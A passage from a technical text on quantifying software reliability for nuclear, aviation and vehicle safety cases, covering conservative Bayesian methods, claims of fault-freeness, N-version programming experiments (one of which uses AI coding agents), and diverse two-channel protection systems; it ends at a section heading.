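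Such a large disagreement has little effect on the pfd because both methods compare a new system with typical ones. If a method overestimates the faults in every system by a factor of ten, the error cancels out when the assessor takes the ratio. A plausible pfd is therefore no evidence that the number of faults is right. BAHAMAS's figures imply that a processor with a fault would fail on about 1.6% of demands. The chance of 460 realistic tests all missing such a fault is less than one in a thousand, so competent testers would almost certainly have found it.

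More operating experience would help, but it may not cover the software that decides when to shut down a reactor. Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, propose estimating a pfd from the SIL, the complexity of the software and its history in use. They had records from more than 60 nuclear-related plants that used the same control platform, and the platform had never had a failure that disabled several units at once. This is good evidence about the operating system that all the plants share. They could not calculate a failure probability from experience for the software that decides when to shut down a particular reactor, because some of its faults can appear only on a real demand and no relevant demand had occurred.

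Comparing one of these methods with another, as Shorthill and colleagues planned to do, would show whether they agree but not whether either is right. Researchers could test the fault estimates more directly by publishing predictions for a few dozen systems before release and then counting the faults users report over the next several years. Bloomfield and Guerra's comparison of a predicted range with five reported faults was a small step in this direction. Testing the pfds would be much harder, because confirming a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence would take about 23,000 failure-free demands for a single system, and engineers who could run that many would have little need for the prediction.

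## From the record of earlier systems to a claim about the next

An assessor can also set aside the faults and judge the next system directly from how the method's earlier products have performed. To know how strong that evidence is, the assessor needs some idea of how much products of the same method can differ.

In their 2018 paper on fault-free software, Zhao and colleagues treat building a system as a random draw, an idea they credit to Eckhardt and Lee (1985). For a given problem, a development method could lead to many different programs, some more likely than others, and each project produces one of them. Every program has its own probability of failure on demand (pfd), so a method has a distribution of pfds. A method is good if most of its distribution is near zero. A narrow distribution means the method is consistent, with programs that are about equally reliable but could all be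 bad.

Firms rarely find out what their distribution looks like, because they usually build each system only once. The best evidence comes from experiments in which many people write the same program.

### Many programs for one specification

The best-known experiment of this kind is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The experiment tested whether the programs would fail independently of one another. They did not, and the number of failures also varied widely from program to program.

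*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| Failures in a million tests | Programs by students | Programs by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 27 |
| 1 to 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 to 99 | 6 | 2 |
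| 100 to 999 | 9 | 18 |
| 1,000 or more | 4 | 1 |

The worst student program failed 9,656 times, which is a pfd of almost 10⁻². The median program failed 97 times, but the average was about 700 because the worst program caused half of all failures. Of the 27 programs, 23 would have satisfied a customer who needed a pfd below 10⁻³, but only 14 would have satisfied one who needed 10⁻⁴. The acceptance tests were far too short to tell these programs apart, since even the worst had a 14% chance of passing 200 tests.

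More than half of the AI agents' programs never failed, so the agents did better overall, but their worst program failed 10,469 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) suggests that the 1986 failure rates were high because the programmers were students, since later experiments with people found much lower rates. The agents' programs also came from 23 different AI models, so the comparison isn't between just two methods. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that programs from the same model are more alike than programs from different models, and more often fail the same tests. An assessor should therefore probably count a change of model as a change of method.

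The distribution also depends on the problem. Many of the agents' faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. If the specification had not required this calculation, the same agents would probably have had a better record. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the distribution for a method and a type of problem together.

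*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification, but an assessor of a reactor protection system is unlikely to have even ten.

### Counting good systems

Suppose an assessor knows only that the method produced k earlier systems and that all of them were good, meaning that each one met its target. If a share q of the method's products are bad, the chance of k good ones in a row is (1 − q)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the share of bad systems:

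q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This is the formula for failure-free tests again, with systems in place of demands. The bound is 26% for 10 systems, 14% for 20, 5% for 59 and 1% for 299. If one of the ten systems is bad, the bound rises from 26% to 39%, and the firm will need 93 systems instead of 59 to bring it down to 5%.

For the same record, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a one in twelve chance that the eleventh system is bad, much lower than the 26% bound. The formula averages over all possible shares of bad systems, weighting each by how well it fits the record, whereas 26% is the largest share that is still plausible given the record. A regulator deciding whether to trust the method will probably care more about the bound, while a customer buying one system may care more about the average.

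Both calculations assume that the earlier systems are known to be good, but their records show only that they haven't failed yet. Suppose every bad system has a pfd of 10⁻³ and each of the ten earlier systems has faced 1,000 demands. A bad system then has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the bound on the share of bad systems rises from 26% to 41%. If the bad systems have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ instead, the ten records provide no bound, because even a method that produced only bad systems would have a 37% chance of ten clean records.

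### Zhao and colleagues' three levels

Zhao and colleagues wanted to handle this uncertainty formally. They thought their mathematical model was the first to turn developers' appeal to past experience into a numerical claim that a system is fault-free.

Defining a good system as a fault-free one may seem unreasonably strict, but a reactor protection system is usually required never to fail in its whole life. A system that will face 100 demands needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10⁻⁴ to have a 99% chance of surviving them all, and one that will face 10,000 needs about 10⁻⁶ for the same chance. An assessor who is 99% confident that the system is fault-free doesn't need to know how many demands it will face. The claim is also more believable than it sounds for simple systems, since the designers may have had a fair chance of getting everything right.

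Some nuclear plants have two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. Multiplying their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) is unsafe because the systems may fail on the same demands. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that an engineer can instead multiply the pfd of one system by the probability that the other contains any fault. For example, if a complex system has a pfd of 10⁻³ and a simple one has a 10% chance of containing a fault, the pair has a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. This figure is cautious because it assumes that the simple system, if faulty, fails whenever the complex one does.

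The model has three levels:

- A system with a given pfd passes or fails each demand, independently of the others.
- The development method determines how likely each pfd is for a new system.
- The assessor is unsure how good the method is, and expresses this as a prior.

The assessor can see only the passes and failures of earlier systems. The assessor uses them to learn about the method, and from that predicts how the next system will perform.

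In the simplest version, a share θ of the method's systems are fault-free, and the rest all have the same known pfd, π. A system can get through n demands without failing either because it is fault-free or because it is faulty and lucky. The chance that k systems all do so is:

L(θ) = [θ + (1 − π)ⁿ(1 − θ)]ᵏ

Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, stresses that θ differs from an assessor's confidence that a particular system is fault-free. The share θ is a fact about the method, while the confidence describes only what the assessor knows.

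### More systems or more tests

An assessor might be 95% confident that at least 90% of the systems built with a method are fault-free, and 90% confident that at least 99% are. She then learns that ten earlier systems have each handled 10,000 demands without failing. Zhao and colleagues assume that any faulty system would have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³.

Many different priors are consistent with her two beliefs, so they use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) and pick the one that leaves her with the most doubt. It has 5% of the probability just below θ = 0.9, another 5% at exactly 0.9, and the remaining 90% at 0.99. A faulty system has less than a one in 20,000 chance of passing 10,000 demands, so L(θ) is practically θ¹⁰. This is 0.349 for θ = 0.9 and 0.904 for θ = 0.99. By Bayes' rule, her doubt that at least 90% of the systems are fault-free becomes:

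(0.05 × 0.349) / (0.05 × 0.349 + 0.05 × 0.349 + 0.90 × 0.904) ≈ 0.021

Ten clean records have cut her doubt from 5% to 2.1%. The effect is small because a method at the 90% level would produce ten clean records about a third of the time. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with more systems, more demands and a lower pfd for the faulty systems.

| Earlier systems | Demands on each | pfd of a faulty system | Doubt afterwards (5% before) |
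|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.96% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.9% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.29% |

With a pfd of 10⁻³, going from 10 systems to 50 reduces the doubt more than fortyfold, while a hundred times as many demands on the original ten makes no visible difference. After 10,000 demands on each, she can already be almost certain that each of the ten is fault-free, so she would learn almost nothing from more. Fifty systems with 10,000 demands each also need far fewer demands in total, but they would cost vastly more because someone has to build 40 more systems.

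More demands do help if the faulty systems fail very rarely. A faulty system with a pfd of 10⁻⁶ will almost certainly pass 10,000 demands, so the assessor learns hardly anything about the method from even 50 clean records of that length. After a million demands, a faulty system still has a 37% chance of a clean record, but that is low enough for the assessor to learn something. A firm whose faults tend to cause failures only rarely therefore needs long records as well as many systems.

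The same evidence supports weak claims better than strong ones. If the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least half the systems are fault-free and a 10% doubt that at least 70% are, ten clean systems reduce the 5% to 0.2%. Her doubt about the 99% level in the first example falls only from 10% to 7.1%, and no number of clean systems could bring it below about 5.3%. The worst prior for that claim includes a method just short of 99%, which no record can distinguish from one that reaches 99%.

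Her beliefs also determine how much she can say about the next system. In the first example, the highest chance of a fault that her beliefs allow in an untested eleventh system falls from 6.4% to about 1.4%. The plain count could not support a figure nearly that low, but she was already 90% sure that at least 99% of the method's systems were fault-free. A more sceptical colleague might start with a 50% doubt about the 90% level and a 60% doubt about the 99% level. The same formula would reduce his 50% doubt to only 31% after ten systems, and to about 1% after 50. With ten systems, the result still depends more on the assessor's opinion of the method than on its record.

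Zhao and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to assume all faulty systems have the same known pfd. Among the student programs that failed at all, the worst failed almost 5,000 times as often as the best.

### Why one belief is too few

An assessor needs to state two beliefs about θ, because Zhao and colleagues proved that an assessor who states only how much they doubt that the method reaches the 90% level can never learn anything from the record, however long it is.

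Suppose the assessor says only that they are 95% sure θ is at least 0.9, leaving a 5% doubt. One prior that fits puts 5% of the probability at θ = 0.8999 and 95% at θ = 0.9. Methods this similar would produce almost the same records, so even a hundred clean systems would leave the doubt at practically 5%. For a longer record, a prior with the two values closer together would also leave the doubt almost unchanged.

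A conservative calculation has to allow for anything the assessor hasn't ruled out, including the possibility, which hardly anyone believes, that the method is one of only two nearly identical ones. The assessor's second belief, that the method probably reaches 99%, solves the problem because it forces some of the probability well above 90%. A method at 99% is noticeably more likely to produce clean records than one at 90%, so the assessor can learn from them.

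### Good news that raises doubt

In their fuller model, Zhao and colleagues allow faulty systems any distribution of pfds. They found that the assessor needs only one extra number, R, rather than the whole distribution. R is the probability that a system built by the method is faulty but still passes n demands. The chance of k clean records is then (θ + R)ᵏ.

The student programs show roughly how large R can be. If each program had run only 10,000 tests, about 11 of the 27 would probably have passed them all. Six of those never failed in a million tests, so about five would be faulty programs that passed every test. R is therefore about 20%, nearly as large as the 22% of programs that may have been fault-free. Over a million tests, R drops to about 0.6%, because almost every faulty program fails at least once.

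Clean records show that θ + R is high, but they don't show how much of that sum is θ. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the assessor has a 5% doubt that θ is at least 90% and is 95% sure that R is at least 9%. After ten clean systems, the worst-case doubt about θ rises from 5% to 5.7%. The same formula gives 8.4% after 50 clean systems and 89% after 500.

The worst prior in this example gives most of the probability to a method that produces 90% fault-free systems, 9% faulty systems that pass, and 1% that fail. It also gives 5% to a method that produces slightly fewer than 90% fault-free systems and whose faulty systems all pass. Because none of the second method's systems fail, a longer run of systems that pass makes it more likely that the assessor is dealing with this method, which falls just short of the claim.

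Salako and Zhao's result about correlated tests has a similar explanation, since a long clean run can favour the wrong hypothesis there too. Zhao and colleagues see such cases as a warning against relying on engineers' intuition, as most engineers would say that another clean system can only be good news. It usually is good news about reliability. In this example, each clean system makes it more likely that the next one will also pass n demands, but less likely that the method reaches 90% fault-free.

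To get around this problem, Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for more information, namely two beliefs about θ, one about R, and an upper limit that R definitely doesn't exceed. With the same two beliefs about θ as before and an upper limit of 0.95% on R, ten clean systems reduce the 5% doubt to 2.1%, and 50 reduce it to 0.05%. If the limit is 6%, ten systems reduce the doubt only to 3.5%. If it is 9.99%, the doubt rises to 5.2%.

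Nearly all the benefit comes from the upper limit on R. The example also assumes the assessor is 95% sure that R is at least 0.9%, which seems oddly precise, but leaving this out would only change the result for 50 systems from 0.05% to 0.08%. The upper limit is much harder to justify. The assessor has to be certain that fewer than one in a hundred of the method's products are faulty yet survive n demands without failing. The student programs would have met this condition after a million tests, but would have missed it by a factor of 20 after 10,000. Long records can therefore be valuable even when they make no difference in the simple model, because they make a low limit on R easier to defend.

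### Negotiating the inputs

The people who supply these beliefs may disagree. Zhao and colleagues imagine a nuclear regulator negotiating with a licensee, the company licensed to run the plant. The licensee wants to claim that a software-based system is probably fault-free. The two sides would argue about the seven numbers behind the claim rather than the claim itself.

They would start with the level of θ that the plant's safety case requires, say 90%, and each would state how much they doubt it. Then they would agree on a higher level, such as 99%, and a value for R, such as 0.9%, and state how much they doubt each of those. Last, they would negotiate the upper limit on R. Zhao and colleagues expect agreement on the levels to be fairly easy, so most of the argument would be over the three degrees of doubt and the upper limit on R.

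In the example, the licensee starts with a 5% doubt about the 90% level and the regulator with 10%. The regulator is also more cautious about the other numbers and puts the upper limit on R at 0.98%, compared with the licensee's 0.95%. After 50 clean systems, the licensee's doubt is 0.05% and the regulator's is 0.12%. Both doubts have fallen by a factor of about a hundred, and the remaining difference between them hardly matters.

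They also tried larger disagreements, changing one input at a time.

| What the regulator believes | Regulator's doubt after 50 clean systems |
|---|---|
| Only slightly more cautious than the licensee throughout | 0.12% |
| Much less sure that R is at least 0.9% | 0.15% |
| Much less sure that the method reaches 99% | 0.24% |
| Starts with a 50% doubt about the 90% level | 1.1% |
| Puts the upper limit on R at 9.8% | 11% |

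A disagreement over the upper limit on R has by far the largest effect. A regulator who thinks that up to 9.8% of systems could be faulty and still pass ends up with slightly more doubt than the 10% they started with, while the licensee's doubt is about 0.05%. More clean systems would eventually bring the two into agreement, but the regulator's doubt would still be about 5% after 1,000 clean systems. They would do better to look for evidence about R, perhaps by checking how many demands it took to reveal known faults in the firm's earlier products.

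The model is probably most useful for finding the source of a disagreement about a supplier's record. Two people who disagree about whether the record is impressive may find it hard to say why. By using the model, they can work out that they agree about the supplier's general standard but disagree about whether its faults tend to be subtle, which they can investigate. Zhao and colleagues made up the numbers, so few people would want to rely on them to license a reactor.

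It is unclear whether anyone would go through with such a negotiation. Zhao and colleagues quote an anonymous reviewer who worried that the results would be hard to apply, but thought that only the regulator would need to understand the model and could then demand the numbers from assessors. This seems optimistic, because an assessor who doesn't understand R is unlikely to give a sensible limit for it. Zhao and colleagues concede that R is hard to estimate. One way is to multiply the chance that a system is faulty by the chance that a faulty system passes n demands, but people are known to be bad at judging the second kind of probability.

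### How many earlier systems there are

The impressive results in these examples all depend on 50 earlier systems, and Zhao and colleagues think few firms will have so many. A firm is most likely to have them if it runs a product line, in which the same team builds a series of similar products with the same tools and under similar budgets and deadlines. With ten clean systems instead of 50, the doubt of the licensee in the negotiation would fall from 5% to 2.1%, and that of the slightly more cautious regulator from 10% to 4.5%. That is a real improvement, but not enough to change either's mind about a method they distrusted.

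An assessor could get a larger sample by pooling systems from many firms that follow the same standard. But those systems would be less alike, and the model requires that all of them, including the new one, come from the same distribution.

The records also need to be the same length, because R is defined for a particular number of demands. If nine systems have each passed 100,000 demands and the tenth has passed only 500, the assessor can treat all ten as if they had passed 500, or leave out the tenth. Leaving it out is usually better. In the simple model with a pfd of 10⁻³, a faulty system has a 61% chance of passing 500 demands, so using all ten records at that length would discard most of the evidence from the other nine.

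The record of one product used in many places can sometimes replace the record of many products. If the same component runs in 50 plants, each with its own operational profile, it may have a different pfd in each. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the plants as the sample, so that θ becomes the share of plants in which the component never fails. This could support quite a strong claim about a 51st plant, provided it is similar to the others.

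A claim of this kind doesn't work in the calculation for two protection systems. The complex system's pfd describes how it performs in one plant, while the share θ describes how the simple system performs across all of them. The fifty-first plant may be difficult for both systems, so an engineer can't simply multiply the two numbers.

If the claim about the simple system does come from a firm's record of building similar products, the assessor adds her doubts about the two systems to get her doubt about the pair. Suppose she has a 5% doubt that the complex system's pfd is below 10⁻³ and, after seeing ten clean products from the firm, a 2.1% doubt that at least 90% of what it builds is fault-free. She can then claim a pfd below 10⁻⁴ for the pair, with a doubt of 7.1%. Even if the firm had built a thousand clean systems, her doubt about the pair would be at least 5%, because the firm's record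 provides no evidence about the complex system.

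## Combining the method's record with tests of the new system

An assessor usually has evidence about both the method and the product, since even a firm that has built ten products with no known faults will test the eleventh. Bayesian updating can combine the two by using the method's record to set the prior and the test results to update it. Researchers at City University in London have developed an approach that uses the record specifically to support the belief that the new system is fault-free.

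### The survival formula

Suppose an assessor has confidence F that a new system is fault-free, and thinks that if it does contain a fault, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is q. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is then:

F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ

A fault-free system survives any number of demands, so the first term does not depend on n. The second term covers faulty systems that happen not to fail, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. With F = 0.9 and q = 10⁻³, the chance of survival is 99% for 100 demands, 94% for 1,000, and 90% for 10,000 or more. Because this chance never falls below F, a belief in fault-freeness is useful for systems with long lives, as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*.

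In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) hypothesise that the formula explains how aircraft certification works. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D, and much of the work is examining requirements and code. This can't measure a failure rate, but it can make an assessor more confident that the software has no faults. On their account, a stricter level gives more confidence in that same claim, whereas IEC 61508 ties each level to a different failure rate. They propose asking certifiers whether this explanation is plausible.

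The second term matters because the belief may be wrong. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 10⁻² chance. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is runs a risk of about 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the bad models. Expensive and carefully checked systems have been that bad. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

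### Updating after clean tests

If the system has passed n tests, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it will survive the next m demands as well:

[F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ]

An assessor rarely knows q. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) and look for the q that gives the lowest answer. The table shows the answer for several values of q when F is 0.9 and the system has passed 1,000 tests.

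| pfd if faulty (q) | Chance that a faulty system passes 1,000 tests | Chance of a fault after the tests | Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 10⁻³ | 37% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 49% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 10% | 0.01% |

The tests would almost certainly have revealed a fault that causes frequent failures, while one that causes very rare failures has probably survived the tests but is unlikely to cause a failure in the next 1,000 demands. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound, the worst case is in between. Here it is a failure probability of about 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, which leaves the system a 97.4% chance of completing the next 1,000 demands without failure.

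Only the ratio of future to past demands matters when there are many of both, so the same calculation covers systems with very different amounts of testing. The last column gives the result of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which uses an ignorance prior and assigns no prior probability to the system being fault-free.

| Future demands, compared with past ones | F = 0.5 | F = 0.9 | F = 0.99 | Starting from ignorance |
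|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% | 91% |
| The same number | 83% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 50% |
| Ten times as many | 60% | 92.7% | 99.3% | 9% |
| A hundred times as many | 52% | 90.5% | 99.1% | 1% |

With a 90% belief that the system is fault-free, the chance that it will survive as many further demands as it survived in testing is about 97%, up from one half without that belief. For a hundred times as many demands, the tests add only half a percentage point to the assessor's initial 90%.

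CBI can give a chance lower than the 50% in the last column. If the assessor states no beliefs at all, the chance is zero, because she hasn't ruled out a prior that gives 100% probability to a pfd close to 1, and no test result can lower that probability.

### Finding the worst prior

The first table assumes that a faulty system has only one possible pfd, q, though an assessor would more naturally spread the probability over many values. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading it can't make the forecast worse. When several pfds are possible, a run of tests without failure makes the high ones much less likely and leaves mostly low ones, which improves the forecast in a way that isn't possible with a single value.

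A prior that looks pessimistic can therefore give optimistic results. Suppose the assessor keeps F at 0.9 but assumes that a faulty system is equally likely to have any pfd from 0 to 1, so the average faulty system would fail on half of its demands. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is about 0.006%, compared with 2.6% in the worst case. Nearly all the faulty systems she considered possible would have failed within a few tests, so passing 1,000 makes her almost certain that the system is fault-free.

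Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for an assessor who can say more than this. She divides the possible pfds into ranges and states how likely the true one is to fall in each. The worst prior puts each range's probability at a single point. If no test has failed, there is a critical pfd, y, and each point lies as close to y as its range allows. A range below y has its probability at the top, a range above y has it at the bottom, and the range that contains y has it at y itself. The worst-case chance of surviving m more demands after n clean ones is then:

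(1 − y)ᵐ × (m + n) / n

Since y also depends on this chance, a computer has to find the two together. In the example with F = 0.9, y is 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, which gives 0.487 × 2, or 97.4% again. If the assessor is also 99% sure that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁴, the worst-case risk over the next 1,000 demands falls from 2.6% to 1.0%.

An assessor who specifies less of her prior may need many more tests. If she gives every probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 0 to 1 equal weight, she needs 4,602 failure-free tests for a 99% chance that the system will survive another 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad considered the case where she trusts only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of pfd: below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. She would then need 46,861 tests, about ten times as many.

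They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. After the 1,000 clean tests, the worst prior for survival leaves a 94.9% chance that the system is fault-free, which is too high to be a cautious figure for that claim. If the system's fault caused a failure only once in a trillion demands, an assessor would learn almost nothing from a clean run of 1,000 about whether the fault was there, and her confidence that the system is fault-free would stay at about 90%. Assuming such a rare fault is therefore the most cautious choice for that claim, but it is nearly the most optimistic choice for predicting whether the system will survive the next 1,000 demands.

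Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) ran into this difficulty in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* when they tried to use tests that found no failures to raise the probability that a system is fault-free. They found the fully conservative answer too pessimistic to be of much practical interest. They therefore ask the assessor to exclude any remaining priors she finds unbelievable. She must do this before seeing any results, because otherwise she could discard the priors whose answers she dislikes.

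A single failure shows that the system is not fault-free, and the worst-case chance of surviving then drops to zero, however many tests the system has passed. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that engineers normally take a supposedly faultless product out of service when it fails. They then either fix it or work out why the failure is tolerable, and both require a new argument. An assessor can keep part of the old argument if she has other beliefs to support it. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, she also thinks that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is very probably no higher than 10⁻⁵. After a failure, enough successful demands can then bring her worst-case chance of surviving another 10,000 demands back up to about 90%. If the bound she believes in is only 10⁻³, that chance can never rise above 0.005%.

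### Bootstrapping

A new type of aircraft might make a thousand test flights before certification and 100 million flights over its life. The tests add almost nothing to F over such a long period. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they count as past experience when regulators consider the next six months with a larger fleet.

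Bishop and colleagues worked out this "bootstrapping" for driverless vehicles. The regulator chooses an acceptable level of confidence, such as 95%. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which that confidence holds. If F is 0.92, the horizon is five times the operation so far, so a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without a mishap can run for another ten. If F is only 0.5, the fleet can still extend its operation, but only by a fifth of its past operation at a time.

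A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than a fleet of constant size. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. A horizon of k times past operation then lasts for √(k + 1) − 1 times the period since production began. For k = 5, this is about 1.45, so a first year without failures justifies roughly another year and a half of operation.

In one example, five vehicles for a restricted site, such as a mine, run for two years. That is 120 vehicle-months, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for these five vehicles. If a factory then starts delivering ten more vehicles a month, the larger fleet will reach 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Delivering three a month for the first year instead keeps the horizon above 15 months. A manufacturer could use such calculations to decide how fast to expand a fleet.

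People are unlikely to believe that a car for public roads is fault-free, but Bishop and colleagues suggest that a low accident rate can take the place of fault-freeness for a short time. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in avoiding accidents during the trial. Future operation can then be three times past operation, so one test car can run in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, treating the low accident rate as fault-freeness is a good approximation for about 100 vehicle-months, over which the chance of an accident at that rate is 1%.

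Bootstrapping spreads the risk out but doesn't remove it. With F at 0.92, there is an 8% chance that the system has a fault, and a fault will cause a mishap if the fleet runs for long enough. Starting small helps because a bad fault will probably appear while there are few vehicles to recall, but the people who share the road with those first vehicles still bear the risk. The first stage is also the hardest to justify. Before any operation, the worst-case confidence is F, which is below the required 95%, so some testing away from the public has to come first.

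### Two channels

A belief in fault-freeness is also useful when two systems protect the same plant. At Sizewell B, nobody thought it plausible to claim this for the primary protection system, which has about 100,000 lines of code, but the hard-wired backup is much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call two such systems channels A and B, and give the rule for combining them as:

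pfd of the pair ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is not fault-free

The pair can fail only if A fails and B has a fault, since a fault-free B always acts. Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the demand, so a failure of A doesn't change the probability that B has one. An assessor can therefore multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B has a fault.

Multiplying two channels' probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) gives the wrong pfd for the pair, because each channel's chance of failing depends on the demand. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³, and the product is 10⁻⁶. But even if the channels fail independently on hard demands, both fail on 1% of them, so the pair's true pfd is 10⁻⁴.

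The result requires B to be fault-free in actual use. A valid proof is not enough, because the specification behind it may be wrong. The formula covers only failures to act, so needless shutdowns require a separate analysis. If anyone finds a fault in B during final testing, the claim no longer holds and the developer has to replace the whole channel.

The most troublesome condition is that the assessor has to know both numbers. If she is unsure of them, and the same things would make both worse, multiplying her two estimates gives too optimistic a result. For example, she might think the firm behind both channels is equally likely to be good or poor. If it is good, A has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and B has a 2% chance of a fault. If it is poor, the figures are 1.9 × 10⁻³ and 18%. Her average estimates are 10⁻³ and 10%, which multiply to 10⁻⁴, but the average of the products in the two cases is 1.7 ×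 10⁻⁴.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that this kind of dependence can come only from mistakes common to both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant needs. That seems too quick if one firm builds both, since an assessor who loses faith in the firm will doubt both channels. Their solution still works if she is generous with it. She sets aside a probability C that something has gone wrong with both channels at once, and assumes that the pair then always fails. This gives a cautious bound of:

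C + (pfd of A × probability that B is not fault-free)

They suggest a C of around 10⁻⁵, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommended for claims about common-cause faults. With a pfd of 10⁻³ for A and a 10% chance of a fault in B, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, of which C contributes only 10⁻⁵. But the total can't be lower than C, however good the channels are. This argument therefore can't support a target of 10⁻⁹, like the one for the UK EPR's protection system, which is 10,000 times lower than C.

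### The source of the 0.9

These results are only as reliable as the belief in fault-freeness behind them. Strigini and Povyakalo distrust expert judgement as a source of this belief. Weather forecasters and bookmakers estimate probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right, whereas an expert on critical software sees few products and may never learn their true pfds. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of safety assessments made before operation that proved badly wrong.

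Strigini and Povyakalo describe two better sources. One is a series of similar products from the same organisation that have proved fault-free. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for successive projects, eight fault-free products in a row give a 90% chance that the next one is fault-free. The other is a barrier model, which would have to predict an average of about 0.1 remaining faults for the same 90% chance.

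Since clean records can't prove that earlier products were fault-free, Strigini and Povyakalo let the assessor claim that the new system's pfd is probably below some tiny value, rather than zero. This weaker claim lowers the worst-case chance that the system survives future demands, and the reduction grows with the number of demands. If the value is 10⁻⁶ and the system has passed 1,000 tests, the chance of surviving another 1,000 demands is hardly lower than it would be with a claim of zero. For the next 100,000 demands, it falls from 90.5% to about 82%.

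Experiments give some indication of whether an F of 0.9 is realistic. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 22% of the student programs passed all of a million tests, as did 56% of the programs written by AI agents. With those shares as F, the worst-case chance that a run without failures would be followed by another of the same length is 64% for a student's program and 86% for an agent's. Professional teams with independent checks should do better, but both shares are far below 0.9, and the programs were small.

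For aircraft software, Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to consider a hundred systems that have met a given group of DO-178C's objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives target. Researchers could also count how many such systems have never failed in service. Rushby and colleagues admit that both approaches have weaknesses. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) instead propose calculating confidence from the way the safety case breaks large claims into smaller ones.

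### Counting the same evidence twice

The prior in Bayes' rule must exclude the evidence used to update it. An assessor who says how sure she is that a system is fault-free may already know that it passed its tests. Suppose that before the tests she would have been 80% sure, and would have expected a faulty system to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. After 1,000 clean tests, her probability that the system is faulty should fall from 20% to 8.4%. If she counts the same tests again, it falls to 3.3% without any new evidence.

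The mistake is harder to spot when the prior comes from a method's record, because the method includes tests. All 27 student programs had passed 200 acceptance tests before the researchers counted how many were fault-free, so the 22% describes programs that have already passed such tests. If a new student program passes them too, its F is still 0.22. To raise F, the assessor needs tests that the earlier programs didn't have to pass to get into the record.

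The same applies to a firm whose products all go through the same six months of trials. If the eleventh product completes its trials without a failure, the firm can't count that as further evidence on top of a prior based on ten products that did the same. It can count the results of longer trials, or of tests by an outside team that the earlier products never faced.

### Assumptions that both kinds of evidence share

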